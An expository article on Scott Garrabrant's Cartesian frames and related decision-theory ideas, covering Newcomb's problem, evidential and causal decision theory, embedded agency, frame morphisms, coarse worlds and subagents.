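# Cartesian frames and finite factored sets: modelling agency, time and counterfactuals in decision problems

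## Decision problems and the assumptions behind the standard models

Cartesian frames and finite factored sets are two mathematical frameworks for describing agents, their options, and the order in which one thing depends on another. Scott Garrabrant, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published the first in 2020 and the second in 2021. A Cartesian frame represents an agent's options as the rows of a matrix whose entries are possible worlds. A finite factored set represents the possible worlds as combinations of independent factors, and the way those factors combine determines an order in time.

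Both frameworks describe the situation to which a decision theory, meaning a rule for picking the best option, applies. Decision theorists already have a standard way of describing such situations, and Garrabrant's proposals are easiest to follow once one knows what it assumes.

### Acts, states and outcomes

The standard way to describe a decision problem is with a table called a decision matrix. Its rows are the acts the agent can choose, its columns are the states the world might be in, and each cell holds the outcome of one act in one state. The states are mutually exclusive and cover every possibility. To compare the acts, a theorist gives each outcome a utility (a number for how good it is) and each state a probability, then calculates each act's expected utility, which is the average of the utilities in its row weighted by the probabilities of the states. The best act is the one with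 the highest expected utility.

A table can mislead even when every cell is right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* opens with a student who is wondering whether to study for an exam. If he is going to pass, he reasons, studying is wasted effort. If he is going to fail, it is wasted effort too. So he had better not study. Suppose that passing is worth 100 to him and studying costs him 10:

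| | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| Study | 90 | −10 |
| Don't study | 100 | 0 |

Not studying is better by 10 in both columns, so decision theorists say that it dominates studying. But it would be silly to conclude that he shouldn't study, because studying makes passing more likely. If it raises his chance of passing from 30 to 80 per cent, the expected utility of studying is 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × (−10) = 70, and that of not studying is 30.

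The student chose the wrong columns. Comparing acts column by column is reliable only when the state does not depend on the act, but whether he passes depends on whether he studies. Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* requires the states in any adequate matrix to be independent of the acts. Alternatively, we can keep the columns and let their probabilities vary from row to row, as in the calculation above. Richard Jeffrey's 1965 theory takes this approach, and Titelbaum, in *Decision Theory*, considers it an improvement on Leonard Savage's older theory because it covers states that depend on acts.

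All this is harmless as long as everyone agrees on what "depend" means. Newcomb's problem is a case where they don't.

### Newcomb's problem

In Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, an agent faces two boxes. One is transparent and contains $1,000, and the other is opaque and contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or take both (two-boxing). A predictor has already forecast the choice. It put the $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it forecast one-boxing and left the box empty otherwise. The agent knows all of this.

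Statements of the problem often say only that the predictor is reliable. To have something to calculate with, let it be right 99 per cent of the time, both for agents who take one box and for agents who take two. (An overall hit rate of 99 per cent would not be enough. A predictor could reach it in a population of two-boxers by forecasting two-boxing every time.)

| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
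|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Two-boxing is $1,000 better in each column, so it dominates. This resembles the student's argument. The reply to the student was that studying helps to bring about a pass, but that reply isn't available here, at least not in the same form, because the choice doesn't affect the boxes' contents, which the predictor settled beforehand. Yet nearly everyone who takes one box gets a million dollars, while nearly everyone who takes both gets a thousand.

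### Evidential and causal decision theory

Evidential decision theory weighs each state by its probability given the act. Armendt takes the formula from Jeffrey; with S₁, S₂ and so on for the states, it is

V(A) = Σᵢ P(Sᵢ | A) × U(A & Sᵢ)

Here P(Sᵢ | A) is the probability that the agent assigns to the state Sᵢ on the supposition that it learns it has done A, and U is the utility of the resulting outcome. Counting one dollar as one unit of utility, the two acts come out as follows:

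- One-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000.
- Two-boxing: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000.

So evidential decision theory recommends one-boxing by a wide margin. With these payoffs, it does so for any predictor accuracy above 50.05 per cent.

The trouble with conditional probabilities is that they register evidence of every kind, including the kind that an agent can do nothing with. A medical condition might cause both a pleasant habit and an illness, although the habit itself is harmless. The habit is then bad news, but giving it up does nothing for one's health. Causal decision theorists want the weights to reflect only what the act brings about. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker proposed in 1972 to replace P(Sᵢ | A) with the probability of a conditional: if the agent were to do A, then Sᵢ would obtain. David Lewis's version of 1981 does without conditionals:

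EU(A) = Σᵢ P(Kᵢ) × U(Kᵢ & A)

Each Kᵢ is what Lewis called a dependency hypothesis, a full account of whether and how the things the agent cares about depend causally on its present acts. The probability of Kᵢ is the same in every row. Newcomb's problem has two such hypotheses: the box is full whatever the agent does, or it is empty whatever the agent does. We write q for the probability that it is full.

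- One-boxing: q × $1,000,000.
- Two-boxing: q × $1,001,000 + (1 − q) × $1,000 = q × $1,000,000 + $1,000.

Two-boxing is worth $1,000 more for every value of q, so an agent should take both boxes whether it is almost sure that the box is full or almost sure that it is empty.

The standard objection to this verdict is that one-boxers end up richer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that causal decision theorists reply that the problem rewards irrationality. They can grant that it would be wise to become disposed to one-box before the predictor makes its forecast, and still hold that giving up $1,000 once the boxes are in place is a mistake. Some people find this reply convincing and others find it absurd. Other decision rules belong to neither camp. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) describes one, under which an agent treats its decision as the output of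 a fixed mathematical function.

Both sides need the table, but the causal side also needs the facts divided into those that the act can influence and those that it can't. The table doesn't provide this division.

### Partitions, and the choice of columns

A world is one complete way things could turn out, at the level of detail the model uses. In its simplest form, Newcomb's problem has four worlds: 1F (the agent takes one box and the opaque box is full), 1E (one box, empty), 2F (both boxes, full) and 2E (both boxes, empty).

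A partition divides a set of worlds into non-overlapping parts that together cover the set. It plays the role of a variable, or of a question whose possible answers are the parts:

- How many boxes does the agent take? {1F, 1E} and {2F, 2E}.
- Is the opaque box full? {1F, 2F} and {1E, 2E}.
- Is the prediction right? {1F, 2E} and {1E, 2F}.

A set of four elements has fifteen partitions. They range from the partition with a single part, which distinguishes none of the elements, to the partition with four parts, which distinguishes all of them.

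*Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets* (Garrabrant, 2021) defines a partition X as finer than a partition Y, and Y as coarser than X, if any two elements that share a part of X also share a part of Y. For example, the partition into {1F, 1E}, {2F} and {2E} is finer than "how many boxes?", since knowing which of its parts the world lies in tells one how many boxes the agent took. "How many boxes?" and "is the box full?" are not comparable, since neither answer determines the other. Garrabrant writes X ≥ Y when X is finer. Most mathematicians write X ≤ Y, but he wants the greater partition to be the one that better tells elements apart.

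We can redraw the Newcomb table with the same worlds and payoffs, but take the columns from the third partition in the list, the accuracy partition. This partition separates the worlds where the prediction is right from those where it is wrong.

| | Prediction right | Prediction wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

Two-boxing no longer dominates, because one-boxing is better in the first column and two-boxing is better only in the second. The first column has a probability of 99 per cent whichever act the agent chooses, so the states are statistically independent of the acts. Weighting the payoffs by these unconditional probabilities gives an expected value of $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing.

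A causal decision theorist can answer that the contents of the box are already settled, so switching from one box to two would turn a right prediction into a wrong one. The agent therefore influences accuracy, so accuracy should not be used to label the columns. This is a good answer, but it relies on a judgement about what causes what. The accuracy columns pass the test if "independent" means probabilistically independent and fail it if it means causally independent, while the reverse is true of the full-or-empty columns.

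The level of detail is also a choice. Savage worried about this as the problem of small worlds. An agent reasons with a coarse table that it can handle, but the best act in that table may not be the best in a more detailed one. Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021) give this problem in *Cartesian Frames* as one reason to want a theory that lets us move between levels of description and track what happens to the acts.

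### Causal graphs and the direction of time

The best-developed account of causation comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. His causal graphs have a node for each variable and an arrow for each direct influence, and no path of arrows leads back to its starting point. For Newcomb's problem, one might draw an arrow from the agent's disposition to the prediction, another from the prediction to the contents of the box, and a third from the disposition to the act. Two variables in such a graph are independent if they have no common ancestor, counting each node as an ancestor of itself. The act and the contents share an ancestor, the disposition, so they may well be correlated even though no path of arrows leads from either to the other. The correlation disappears when the disposition is held fixed, because the only connection between them runs through it. Pearl's general test, d-separation,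 extends this reasoning to any set of variables held fixed. Researchers can also often use the independences in a body of data to infer which way some of the arrows must point, and so which variables come before others.

Pearl's graphs give the causal decision theorist's judgement a definite form, but they still depend on earlier judgements. Garrabrant points out that Pearl's method takes in a list of variables along with statistical data, and that the results depend quite a bit on that list. A doctor who misidentifies a symptom, for example, may then reason from the wrong variables.

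Including every definable variable, meaning every partition of the set of worlds, would avoid having to choose among them, but many partitions determine one another. In the Newcomb case, any two of the act, the contents of the box and whether the prediction was right determine the third. Garrabrant objects that Pearl's methods, as presented in the early chapters of his book *Causality*, lack the tools to infer an order among variables with such tight logical ties without data from interventions.

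The arrows also bring in an assumption about time. They run from earlier to later and never form a loop, so the whole problem must have a single order. In Newcomb's problem, the agent physically chooses after the predictor fills the box. Garrabrant (2021), in *Saving Time*, doubts that this order is enough, because an abstract model of the choice comes before the box is filled.

### Embedded agency

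The table also implicitly assumes that the boundary between the agent and the world has already been drawn, because its rows are the agent's options and its columns are states of the world.

In *Embedded Agents*, Demski and Garrabrant (2018) illustrate a "dualistic" agent with a video game player, who sits outside the game and interacts with it only through the controls and the screen. A well-known formal model of this type is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's ideal agent, which reasons about every computable environment it might be in. The successor paper, *Embedded Agency* (2019), also by Demski and Garrabrant, objects that AIXI defines intelligence only by making the agent much bigger than its environment. Real agents are smaller than the world and are part of it. They can't hold a complete model of the world, since the model would have to include them too. Other things can alter their parts, and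 other agents can study and predict them. The embedded agency programme studied what good reasoning would be for such an agent.

Choice is hard to describe. The paper's simplest case is an agent that wants more money and can take $5 or $10. Suppose it knows its own program well enough to know that it will take the $5. When it considers what would happen if it took the $10, it starts from a false assumption. In classical logic anything follows from a falsehood, so in some formal set-ups the agent can prove that taking the $10 would leave it worse off. It then takes the $5 because of that proof, which makes the assumption false.

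Making the agent slightly uncertain about its own action doesn't reliably help. An agent might be nearly certain that it always turns left, and believe that it would turn right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It would then expect right turns to go badly because of the damage, regardless of what lies on the right. Another approach is to make the agent occasionally choose acts at random and learn from the results. This works in many cases, but *Embedded Agency* gives a counterexample in which the agent applies for a job as a security guard and the interviewer can read its source code. The interviewer might fail to predict a rare, random theft and hire the agent anyway, but would reject an agent with a settled policy of stealing. The agent would therefore draw the wrong conclusion from its random trials about the effects of stealing regularly.

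To compare agents in a decision problem from outside, one must already have carved the universe into an agent and a remainder with an agent-shaped hole in it, "which is most of the work", as Demski and Garrabrant observe. One can then simply try different agents in the hole and see which does best. Newcomb's problem makes the carving harder because the predictor contains something that behaves like the agent, so there is more than one candidate for the piece to cut out.

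In *Finite Factored Sets*, the talk that introduced the second framework, Garrabrant (2021) says his main motivation is to reduce existential risk. He tries to do this by becoming less confused about agency and optimization so that people can align advanced AI systems, though the mathematics doesn't depend on that motivation.

The Cartesian frames posts appeared in late 2020. The first, *Introduction to Cartesian Frames*, opens by objecting that traditional models of agency treat the agent, the environment and a stable exchange of inputs and outputs between them as basic, and that they commit to one way of dividing the world into variables. In *Cartesian Frames*, a talk of 25 October 2020, Garrabrant (2020) lists Hutter's agent model, Pearl's causality and game theory as the idea's conceptual sources. *Saving Time*, a preamble to the posts on factored sets, appeared on 18 May 2021, and the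 posts themselves began on 23 May.

Two papers came out in September 2021. The one on Cartesian frames, which Garrabrant wrote with Daniel Herrmann and Josiah Lopez-Wild for philosophers, covers only a small part of the material in the posts. The one on factored sets, which he wrote alone, contains the definitions and proofs. MIRI (2024) announced that its Agent Foundations team, including Garrabrant, would leave at the end of June 2024 and continue as independent researchers.

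## Cartesian frames: an agent's options as a matrix over possible worlds

A Cartesian frame looks like a decision matrix, but its cells hold possible worlds and it has no probabilities. Let W be a set of possible worlds. A Cartesian frame over W is a triple C = (A, E, ·), where A and E are sets and · is a function from A × E to W. A × E is the set of all pairs with one member from A and one from E, so the function puts a world in every cell of the matrix.

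The set A contains the agent's options, E contains the possible states of the environment, and a · e is the world that results when the agent takes option a and the environment is in state e. An option is a way the agent can choose to be, which could be a single movement or a plan for a whole year. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* deliberately avoids calling options "actions" or "outputs". The environment is everything else, including other agents and what they do. E can also represent the agent's uncertainty about what its behaviour would lead to. Each column is then a hypothesis about which world would follow from each option, much like Lewis's dependency hypotheses.

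The function has a value for every pair of row and column, so no option rules out any column. This is a kind of independence between agent and environment, though it is weaker than probabilistic or causal independence.

A and E can be infinite or empty, the same world can fill several cells, and some worlds in W may not appear at all. The worlds that appear in the matrix make up the frame's image. The name "Cartesian" refers both to the Cartesian product A × E and to the Cartesian soul, which is separate from the physical world as a frame's agent is from its environment.

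Time is missing from the definition too. Garrabrant illustrates this with the ultimatum game. One player offers the other either 6 or 3 out of 12 points, and the other accepts or rejects. If the second player rejects, both get nothing. We can take the second player as the agent and let each world be a pair of payoffs, with the first player's payoff written first:

| | Offer of 6 | Offer of 3 |
|---|---|---|
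| Accept either offer | 6, 6 | 9, 3 |
| Accept only 6 | 6, 6 | 0, 0 |
| Accept only 3 | 0, 0 | 9, 3 |
| Reject either offer | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Each row is a policy, because it fixes a reply to both offers. Game theorists call a table like this the normal form of the game. The extensive form is a tree that also shows who moves first and what each player knows when moving. Garrabrant describes much of his project as trying to infer the extensive form from the normal form, after deleting the labels. One clue in this table is that, for any two rows, some row matches the first under an offer of 6 and the second under an offer of 3, as one would expect if the agent hears the offer before replying. Garrabrant's definitions of what an agent can control and observe rely on patterns like this.

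### Drawing the line between agent and environment

Many frames can share the same set of worlds. Rohin Shah, a DeepMind researcher who summarised the posts in his *Alignment Newsletter*, gives the example of a sports team. A match can validly be described with the whole team as the agent and the playing field and opposing team as its environment. The same match can also be described with a single player as the agent, in which case the player's team-mates are part of the environment too.

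His other example is unnatural on purpose. Let the agent be the atmosphere, which can trap sunlight or not, and let the environment be the ice sheets, which can melt or not:

| | Ice melts | Ice doesn't melt |
|---|---|---|
| Trap sunlight | Hot | Neutral |
| Don't trap sunlight | Neutral | Cool |

Shah agrees that nobody should model the atmosphere as an agent. But the definition allows it, and the example makes it hard to bring in unstated assumptions about minds or intentions.

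We could just as well make the ice sheets the agent and the atmosphere the environment. The dual of a frame C = (A, E, ·) is the frame C* = (E, A, ⋆), where e ⋆ a = a · e. Taking the dual transposes the matrix. The climate matrix happens to be symmetric, so this leaves the worlds in place and swaps only the labels. Taking the dual twice gives back the original frame.

Duality is mathematically trivial, but its meaning is less clear. Calling a row possible means that the agent could choose it, while calling a column possible may mean only that the agent can't rule it out. Transposing the matrix swaps rows and columns. Shah points out that every notion that applies to agents therefore has a counterpart for environments, though the counterpart may not have a nice philosophical interpretation.

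Any set of worlds also allows two extreme frames. The first has a single column and a row for every world, so the agent chooses which world occurs. Its dual has a single row and a column for every world, so the agent has no influence over which world occurs. *Cartesian Frames Definitions*, a list that accompanies the posts, uses ⊥ for the first and 1 for the second.

### Morphisms

With so many frames available, we need a way to compare them. Garrabrant and colleagues use the example of a driver who can take a seaside road or the highway. In sunshine, the seaside road gets her there on time with a good view. Cloud spoils the view, and rain spoils the view and makes her late as well. The highway always gets her there on time. The worlds in this frame are numbers that represent how much she likes each outcome:

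| | Rain | Cloud | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seaside | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| Highway | 5 | 5 | 5 |

She then discovers a road through the countryside that is as fast as the highway and has a nice view in any weather:

| | Rain | Cloud | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seaside | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| Highway | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Country | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The second frame clearly extends the first, and a morphism makes the relationship exact. Let C = (A, E, ·) and D = (B, F, ⋆) be frames over the same W. A morphism from C to D is a pair of functions, g from A to B and h from F to E, such that

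a · h(f) = g(a) ⋆ f for every a in A and every f in F.

In the driver's case, g sends the seaside road and the highway each to itself, and h sends each kind of weather to itself. All six equations hold, so there is a morphism from the first frame to the second. There is no morphism in the other direction, because the country road's counterpart in the first frame would have to yield a 6, and that frame contains no 6.

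A morphism from C to D lets the agent of C act in the environment of D, which is why g runs forwards, from C to D, while h runs backwards. The agent chooses an option a from its own frame, and D's environment supplies a state f. The option and the state belong to different matrices, so one of them has to be translated before we can look up the resulting world. We can translate the option into D's terms and look up g(a) ⋆ f, or translate the state into C's terms and look up a · h(f). The equation requires both methods to give the same world. Shah calls a morphism an interface for this reason.

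If both functions ran forwards, the definition would be too permissive. Suppose the second frame also had a column for snow, with values 0, 2 and 3. We could still map every cell of the first frame to an identical cell of the second and ignore the snow, even though the driver of the first frame would be unprepared for it. Because h runs backwards, it has to match snow with some weather in the first frame that gives the same results. There is no such weather, so no morphism exists between the two frames once we add snow.

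In his October 2020 talk, Garrabrant also takes a morphism from C to D as a sign that D's agent is at least as strong as C's. This fits the country road example, since an agent that gains options can still do whatever it could before. Removing columns also makes an agent stronger in this sense, because it has fewer contingencies to handle. But a stronger agent is not always better off. If we delete the Sun column from the driver's first frame, there is still a morphism from the original frame to the reduced one, even though she has lost her only chance of a 7.

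A more surprising case is a frame with one row, one column and the number 5 in its only cell. There are morphisms in both directions between this tiny frame and the driver's first frame:

- From the tiny frame to the driver's, g sends the only option to the highway, which yields 5 in all weathers.
- From the driver's frame to the tiny one, g sends both roads to the only option and h sends the only state to Cloud, where both roads yield 5.

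Each agent is therefore "at least as strong" as the other. The driver has more options, but the agent in the tiny frame faces fewer environments. A driver who has to take the highway and a driver who knows that it will be cloudy both end up with a 5, but for different reasons. This is one of several caveats Shah gives about interpreting the relation as strength.

Morphisms also chain together. If (g₀, h₀) leads from C₀ to C₁ and (g₁, h₁) leads from C₁ to C₂, we apply the g's in order and the h's in reverse order. For an option a of C₀ and a state f of C₂, applying the condition twice gives

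a · h₀(h₁(f)) = g₀(a) · h₁(f) = g₁(g₀(a)) · f,

where each dot stands for the function of the frame concerned. The result is a morphism from C₀ to C₂. Since every frame also has a morphism to itself that changes nothing, the frames over W form what mathematicians call a category, with frames as its objects and morphisms as its arrows. Duality reverses the arrows: a morphism (g, h) from C to D becomes a morphism (h, g) from D* to C*.

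### When two frames describe the same situation

The simplest kind of sameness is isomorphism. Two frames are isomorphic if some morphism between them has a g and an h that both match elements one to one, which means that the frames differ only in the names and order of their rows and columns. This is too strict for most purposes. Suppose we distinguish two lanes of the highway and two kinds of cloudy weather:

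| | Rain | Cool cloud | Mild cloud | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seaside | 1 | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| Highway, left lane | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Highway, right lane | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

This frame isn't isomorphic to the driver's first frame, which has fewer rows and columns. But both lanes lead to the same world in any given weather, and so do the two kinds of cloud on any given road. If we delete one lane and one kind of cloud, we get the first frame back.

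Garrabrant and colleagues call a frame biextensional if it has no duplicate rows or columns. Merging the duplicates in any frame produces its biextensional collapse, whether we start with the rows or the columns. Two frames are biextensionally equivalent if their collapses are isomorphic. The theory mostly treats equivalent frames as interchangeable.

Whether two rows are duplicates depends on which details the worlds include. If W had separate worlds for her driving in the left lane and in the right lane, the two rows would contain different worlds and neither would be redundant. Anyone who thinks a difference between options matters must therefore include it in the worlds, because the labels on rows and columns don't affect whether they are duplicates.

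The paper also gives a second definition, which uses only morphisms. Two morphisms (g₀, h₀) and (g₁, h₁) from C to D are homotopic if the mixed pair (g₀, h₁) is also a morphism. C and D are homotopy equivalent if there is a morphism in each direction and composing the two in either order gives a morphism homotopic to the one that changes nothing. The appendix proves that this definition agrees with the one based on deleting duplicates.

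Under the second definition, the driver's frame and the tiny frame aren't equivalent, even though there are morphisms both ways. Going from the driver's frame to the tiny one and back sends every road to the highway. This is homotopic to the identity morphism only if the highway gives the same result as the seaside road in every kind of weather, but in rain the highway gives 5 and the seaside road gives 1.

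### Chu spaces

Mathematicians knew this structure before Garrabrant applied it to agency. Cartesian frames are exactly Chu spaces, which generalise matrices and various algebraic and ordered structures, and the category of frames over W is the category Chu(W). Barr studied categories of this type systematically in 1979. Garrabrant says he uses a new name because he has a specific interpretation in mind, and because that interpretation draws attention to different mathematical questions.

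One benefit of Cartesian frames is that they come with operations for combining them. Suppose the driver could also take a train, which is worth 6 to her if it is punctual and 2 if it is late. The train has its own frame, D, with one row and two columns. The sum of the two frames, C ⊕ D, pools their options and pairs their environment states. The driver now has three options (seaside, highway and train), and there are six columns, one for each combination of weather and punctuality. Each column covers both weather and punctuality because the driver chooses whether to drive or take the train, and the environment's state must determine the outcome in either case.

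The product, C & D, instead pools the columns and pairs up the options. If she doesn't control whether she has the car today, she needs a plan for both cases, such as "seaside if I have the car, train if I don't". The matrix has two rows, one for each road she might plan to take, and five columns, three for the weather and two for the train. The two rows are the same in the train columns. Sum and product are dual, meaning that transposing both frames, taking their sum and transposing the result gives their product.

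Each of two frames has a morphism to their sum, and if both have morphisms to a third frame, so does the sum. The sum is thus the weakest agent that is at least as strong as both. Another operation, the tensor, represents two agents acting as a team.

These operations correspond to the connectives of linear logic, in which a proof can use each premise only once, so anyone working with frames can borrow theorems as well as notation. But the correspondence doesn't support interpreting the rows as an agent's options, because theorems about Chu spaces hold whether the rows represent a person's choices or states of the atmosphere. In 2021, Garrabrant and his co-authors said only that it would be interesting to see whether the link with linear logic proved fruitful.

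### Free choice in a deterministic world

The framework assumes that the agent can freely choose any member of A, and doesn't explain what this ability consists in. Decision theorists have long done the same. Garrabrant and his co-authors quote Jeffrey's definition of an act as a proposition that is "within the agent's power to make true if he pleases".

One objection is that a deterministic world contains no such agents. Suppose the laws of physics and yesterday's state of the world fix that the driver takes the highway today. Then the seaside row describes something that was never going to happen. The objection is stronger here because the embedded agency programme treats agents as physical parts of the world.

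Shah accepts the premise, writing that one can't directly apply a Cartesian frame to deterministic physical laws. On his reading, a frame models what agency looks like "from the inside", and it suitably describes the perspective of a part of the world that we already treat as able to choose. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* similarly borrows the sharp separation of agent and environment from models like AIXI, but treats it as a useful approximation with known limits that we impose on an embedded world. In a comment beneath the post, Ben Pace writes that the more he treats facts about the world as things he can't change, the more he restricts his own agency. In a frame, an agent who regards everything as settled has one row, meaning a single option.

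This reply is enough to make the framework coherent. A driver choosing a route has to consider both roads, even if a well-informed physicist could predict which one she will take. But the reply does not solve the hardest part of the embedded agency problem. The agent who knew that it would take the $5 had trouble working out what would happen if it took the $10. In a frame, the cell for taking the $10 already contains a world because whoever built the frame put one there. The definition gives no method for choosing that world, so a frame can contain the right answer without showing how an agent inside the world could find it.

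Cartesian frames also give no criterion for which parts of the world to treat as agents. We can write a frame with the atmosphere as the agent as easily as one with the driver as the agent. Shah cautions readers not to expect a result that would let them look at a neural network and find the agents in it.

Frames are interesting when W leaves out some details. If the members of W were complete microscopic histories, each would presumably contain traces of both the agent's choice and the environment's state. Every cell would then hold a different world, and the matrix would be little more than a record of those choices and states. In the ultimatum game, a complete history would include the second player's plans for the offer that the first player did not make, so the matrix would have none of the repeated entries that make it informative.

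Garrabrant hopes eventually to make choice look less special. He pictures the world as an enormous static object in which one part looks like a function of another at some levels of description. Agency would be one case of this, and whether we saw it would depend partly on which details we group together. But someone still has to supply the set of options that a frame starts with.

### What a bare frame leaves out

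A frame describes what an agent could do, not what it will or should do. Garrabrant says the theory isn't about utilities or game-theoretic rationality. To recommend an action, we would have to add utilities, probabilities and a rule of choice to the frame.

Utilities are easy to add, because any function from worlds to numbers turns a frame over W into a frame over numbers. The driver's matrices arise this way. Adding a second function for the environment's utilities would turn the frame into the normal form of a two-player game, although Garrabrant admits it is a bit weird for an environment to have preferences.

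Utilities alone can settle some comparisons, such as that between the country road and the highway, because the country road is better in every column. But dominance is a reliable guide only if the columns are well chosen, as the student's argument against studying showed. Other comparisons need probabilities. If r, c and s are the probabilities of rain, cloud and sun, and they don't depend on the driver's choice, the seaside road has an expected utility of r + 5c + 7s. It beats the highway if sun is more than twice as likely as rain, and it beats the country road only if s is greater than 5r + c.

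Garrabrant and colleagues leave this extension for future work, but suggest adding a probability measure over environments so that one could state within the framework that an agent maximises expected utility. A single measure gives every row the same weights, as Lewis's causal formula does. It wouldn't commit the framework to two-boxing, because Newcomb's problem can be written as either the full-or-empty table or the right-or-wrong table, and both are frames over the same four worlds.

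## Subagents, commitments and levels of description

The driver's two highway lanes counted as a single option because the worlds didn't include which lane she was in. The number of options an agent has therefore depends on how much detail the worlds contain. Garrabrant's framework includes an exact procedure for changing the amount of detail, and it uses the same tools to define what it means for one agent to be part of another.

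### Moving to a coarser set of worlds

Let p be a function from a set of worlds W to another set V. Garrabrant and colleagues call V a coarse version of W if every member of V is the value of p for at least one world in W. Choosing p then amounts to choosing a partition of W, with one part for each member of V. To move a frame C = (A, E, ·) from W to V, we keep its rows and columns and apply p to every cell. In the new frame, p°(C), option a and state e produce p(a · e).

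In one example, an agent chooses whether to ask for chocolate. The environment determines which fruit is on offer and whether there is any chocolate.

| | Oranges | Apples | Oranges and chocolate | Apples and chocolate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for chocolate | orange | apple | chocolate | chocolate |
| Don't ask | orange | apple | orange | apple |

No two columns are the same. But suppose we care only about how much the agent enjoys its snack, and it values either fruit at 2 and chocolate at 3. Then p sends "orange" and "apple" to 2 and "chocolate" to 3. The top row becomes 2, 2, 3, 3 and the bottom row 2, 2, 2, 2. The first two columns are now duplicates, and so are the last two. Merging them gives a smaller matrix:

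| | Fruit only | Fruit and chocolate |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for chocolate | 2 | 3 |
| Don't ask | 2 | 2 |

V does not distinguish between kinds of fruit. *Functors and Coarse Worlds*, an earlier post in Garrabrant's series, treats W and V as two models that divide up the same situation differently. Any morphism between two frames over W is still a morphism after the move to V, because cells that held the same world still do. New morphisms can also appear, since cells that held different worlds may now hold the same one.

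This bears on Savage's problem of small worlds, which is to determine when the best act in a coarse table is also the best in a more detailed one, which may include distinctions that the agent has no concepts for. Frames make part of the answer easy to state. If the utility of a detailed world depends only on its coarse version, every cell keeps its utility when we apply p. Merged columns add their probabilities, so no act's expected utility changes. The snack example meets this condition because p is itself the agent's utility. Suppose instead that the agent would value an apple at 4. In the small matrix, asking for chocolate is never worse than not asking, but in the large one it gives the agent 1 less utility whenever there are apples and chocolate. An agent with only the small matrix couldn't find this out, so it couldn't tell whether the condition holds. Garrabrant and his co-authors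 expect their tools to help with Savage's problem, but they don't claim to have solved it.

An agent may also understand a question but be unable to work out the answer, as with a distant digit of π. This is called logical uncertainty, and coarsening doesn't help with it. A frame needs a set of possible worlds, but only one value of the digit is possible. In *Category-theory-first approaches*, Garrabrant describes the connection between frames and logical uncertainty as a major open problem.

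Going back from V to W takes extra information, because a coarse world may correspond to several detailed ones. A second frame can supply it. Let its rows be the members of V and its columns the possible fruits:

| | Oranges | Apples |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | orange | apple |
| 3 | chocolate | chocolate |

Whenever the small snack matrix yields a 2 or a 3, we look up that row here. A column must now say both whether there is chocolate and which fruit there is, which makes four columns, and the result is the original snack matrix. In general, let D = (V, E, ·) be a frame over W whose rows are the members of V, and let Z = (B, F, ⋆) be a frame over V. Plugging Z into D gives

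D°(Z) = (B, F × E, ⋄), where b ⋄ (f, e) = (b ⋆ f) · e.

### What makes one agent part of another

Here the outcome of Z is a row of D. The rows of D are the options of D's agent, so Z's agent helps to decide what D's agent does. Garrabrant and his co-authors base one definition of a subagent, the currying definition, on this idea. (In programming, currying means giving a function its arguments one at a time.) C's agent is a subagent of D's agent if it plays a game whose result is the option that D's agent takes. For example, a footballer is a subagent of her team because she and her team-mates together determine what the team does, and the team and its opponents then determine the result of the match. Formally, C is a subagent of D, written C ◁ D, if there is a frame Z over D's set of options such that C is biextensionally equivalent to D°(Z).

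The categorical definition uses only morphisms. Intuitively, whatever circumstances C's agent is in, its choices there match choices that D's agent could make in some circumstances of its own. Formally, let ⊥ be the frame with one row for every world and a single column. Every morphism from C to ⊥ must be a morphism from C to D followed by one from D to ⊥. A morphism from C to ⊥ is determined by the column e of C to which it sends the single column of ⊥. The condition therefore holds exactly when, for every column e of C, some morphism (g, h) from C to D has h(f) = e for some column f of D.

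The two definitions are equivalent. To get from morphisms to a game, we let the rows of Z be C's options and the columns be all the morphisms from C to D. The cell in row a and column (g, h) contains g(a), where g is the morphism's map from C's options to D's. Each morphism then represents one thing the rest of the team might do.

Being a subagent is a stricter condition than having a morphism. There is a morphism from the driver's first frame to the same frame without its Sun column. But the first frame isn't a subagent of the reduced one, because no column in the reduced frame can replace Sun, where the seaside road gives the driver a 7.

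### Fewer options, or a share in the decision

The definition covers two relationships that look different. An additive subagent faces the same environment as the larger agent but has fewer options. Formally, there are sets X, Y and Z, with X contained in Y, and a function from Y × Z to W. The subagent's frame is equivalent to the one with options X and environment Z, and the larger agent's frame is equivalent to the one with options Y and environment Z.

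If the driver vows never to use the country road again, her options shrink from Y = {seaside, highway, country} to X = {seaside, highway}. Z is the weather in both cases, and each remaining road still leads to the same result in each kind of weather. So the driver after her commitment is an additive subagent of the driver before it.

A multiplicative subagent is one member of a team. Suppose that Ana chooses the food for a shared dinner, curry or pizza, and Ben chooses the drink, beer or cola. Together they can bring about any of four dinners, so the team's frame has four rows and, if nothing else matters, one column. Ana's own frame puts Ben in the environment:

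| | Ben orders beer | Ben orders cola |
|---|---|---|
| Curry | curry and beer | curry and cola |
| Pizza | pizza and beer | pizza and cola |

The formal definition uses three sets X, Y and Z and a function from X × Y × Z to W. The team has options X × Y and environment Z, while the member has options X and environment Y × Z. Here X is the set of food choices and Y the set of drink choices. The names "additive" and "multiplicative" fit because we get the larger agent back by adding rows in the driver's case and by multiplying Ana's options by Ben's in the team's case.

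A frame represents only one agent at a time, so Ben's frame has to put Ana among the columns in turn. A later post, *higher dimension cartesian objects and aligning tiling*, gives each agent its own axis, though it calls its mathematics incredibly messy.

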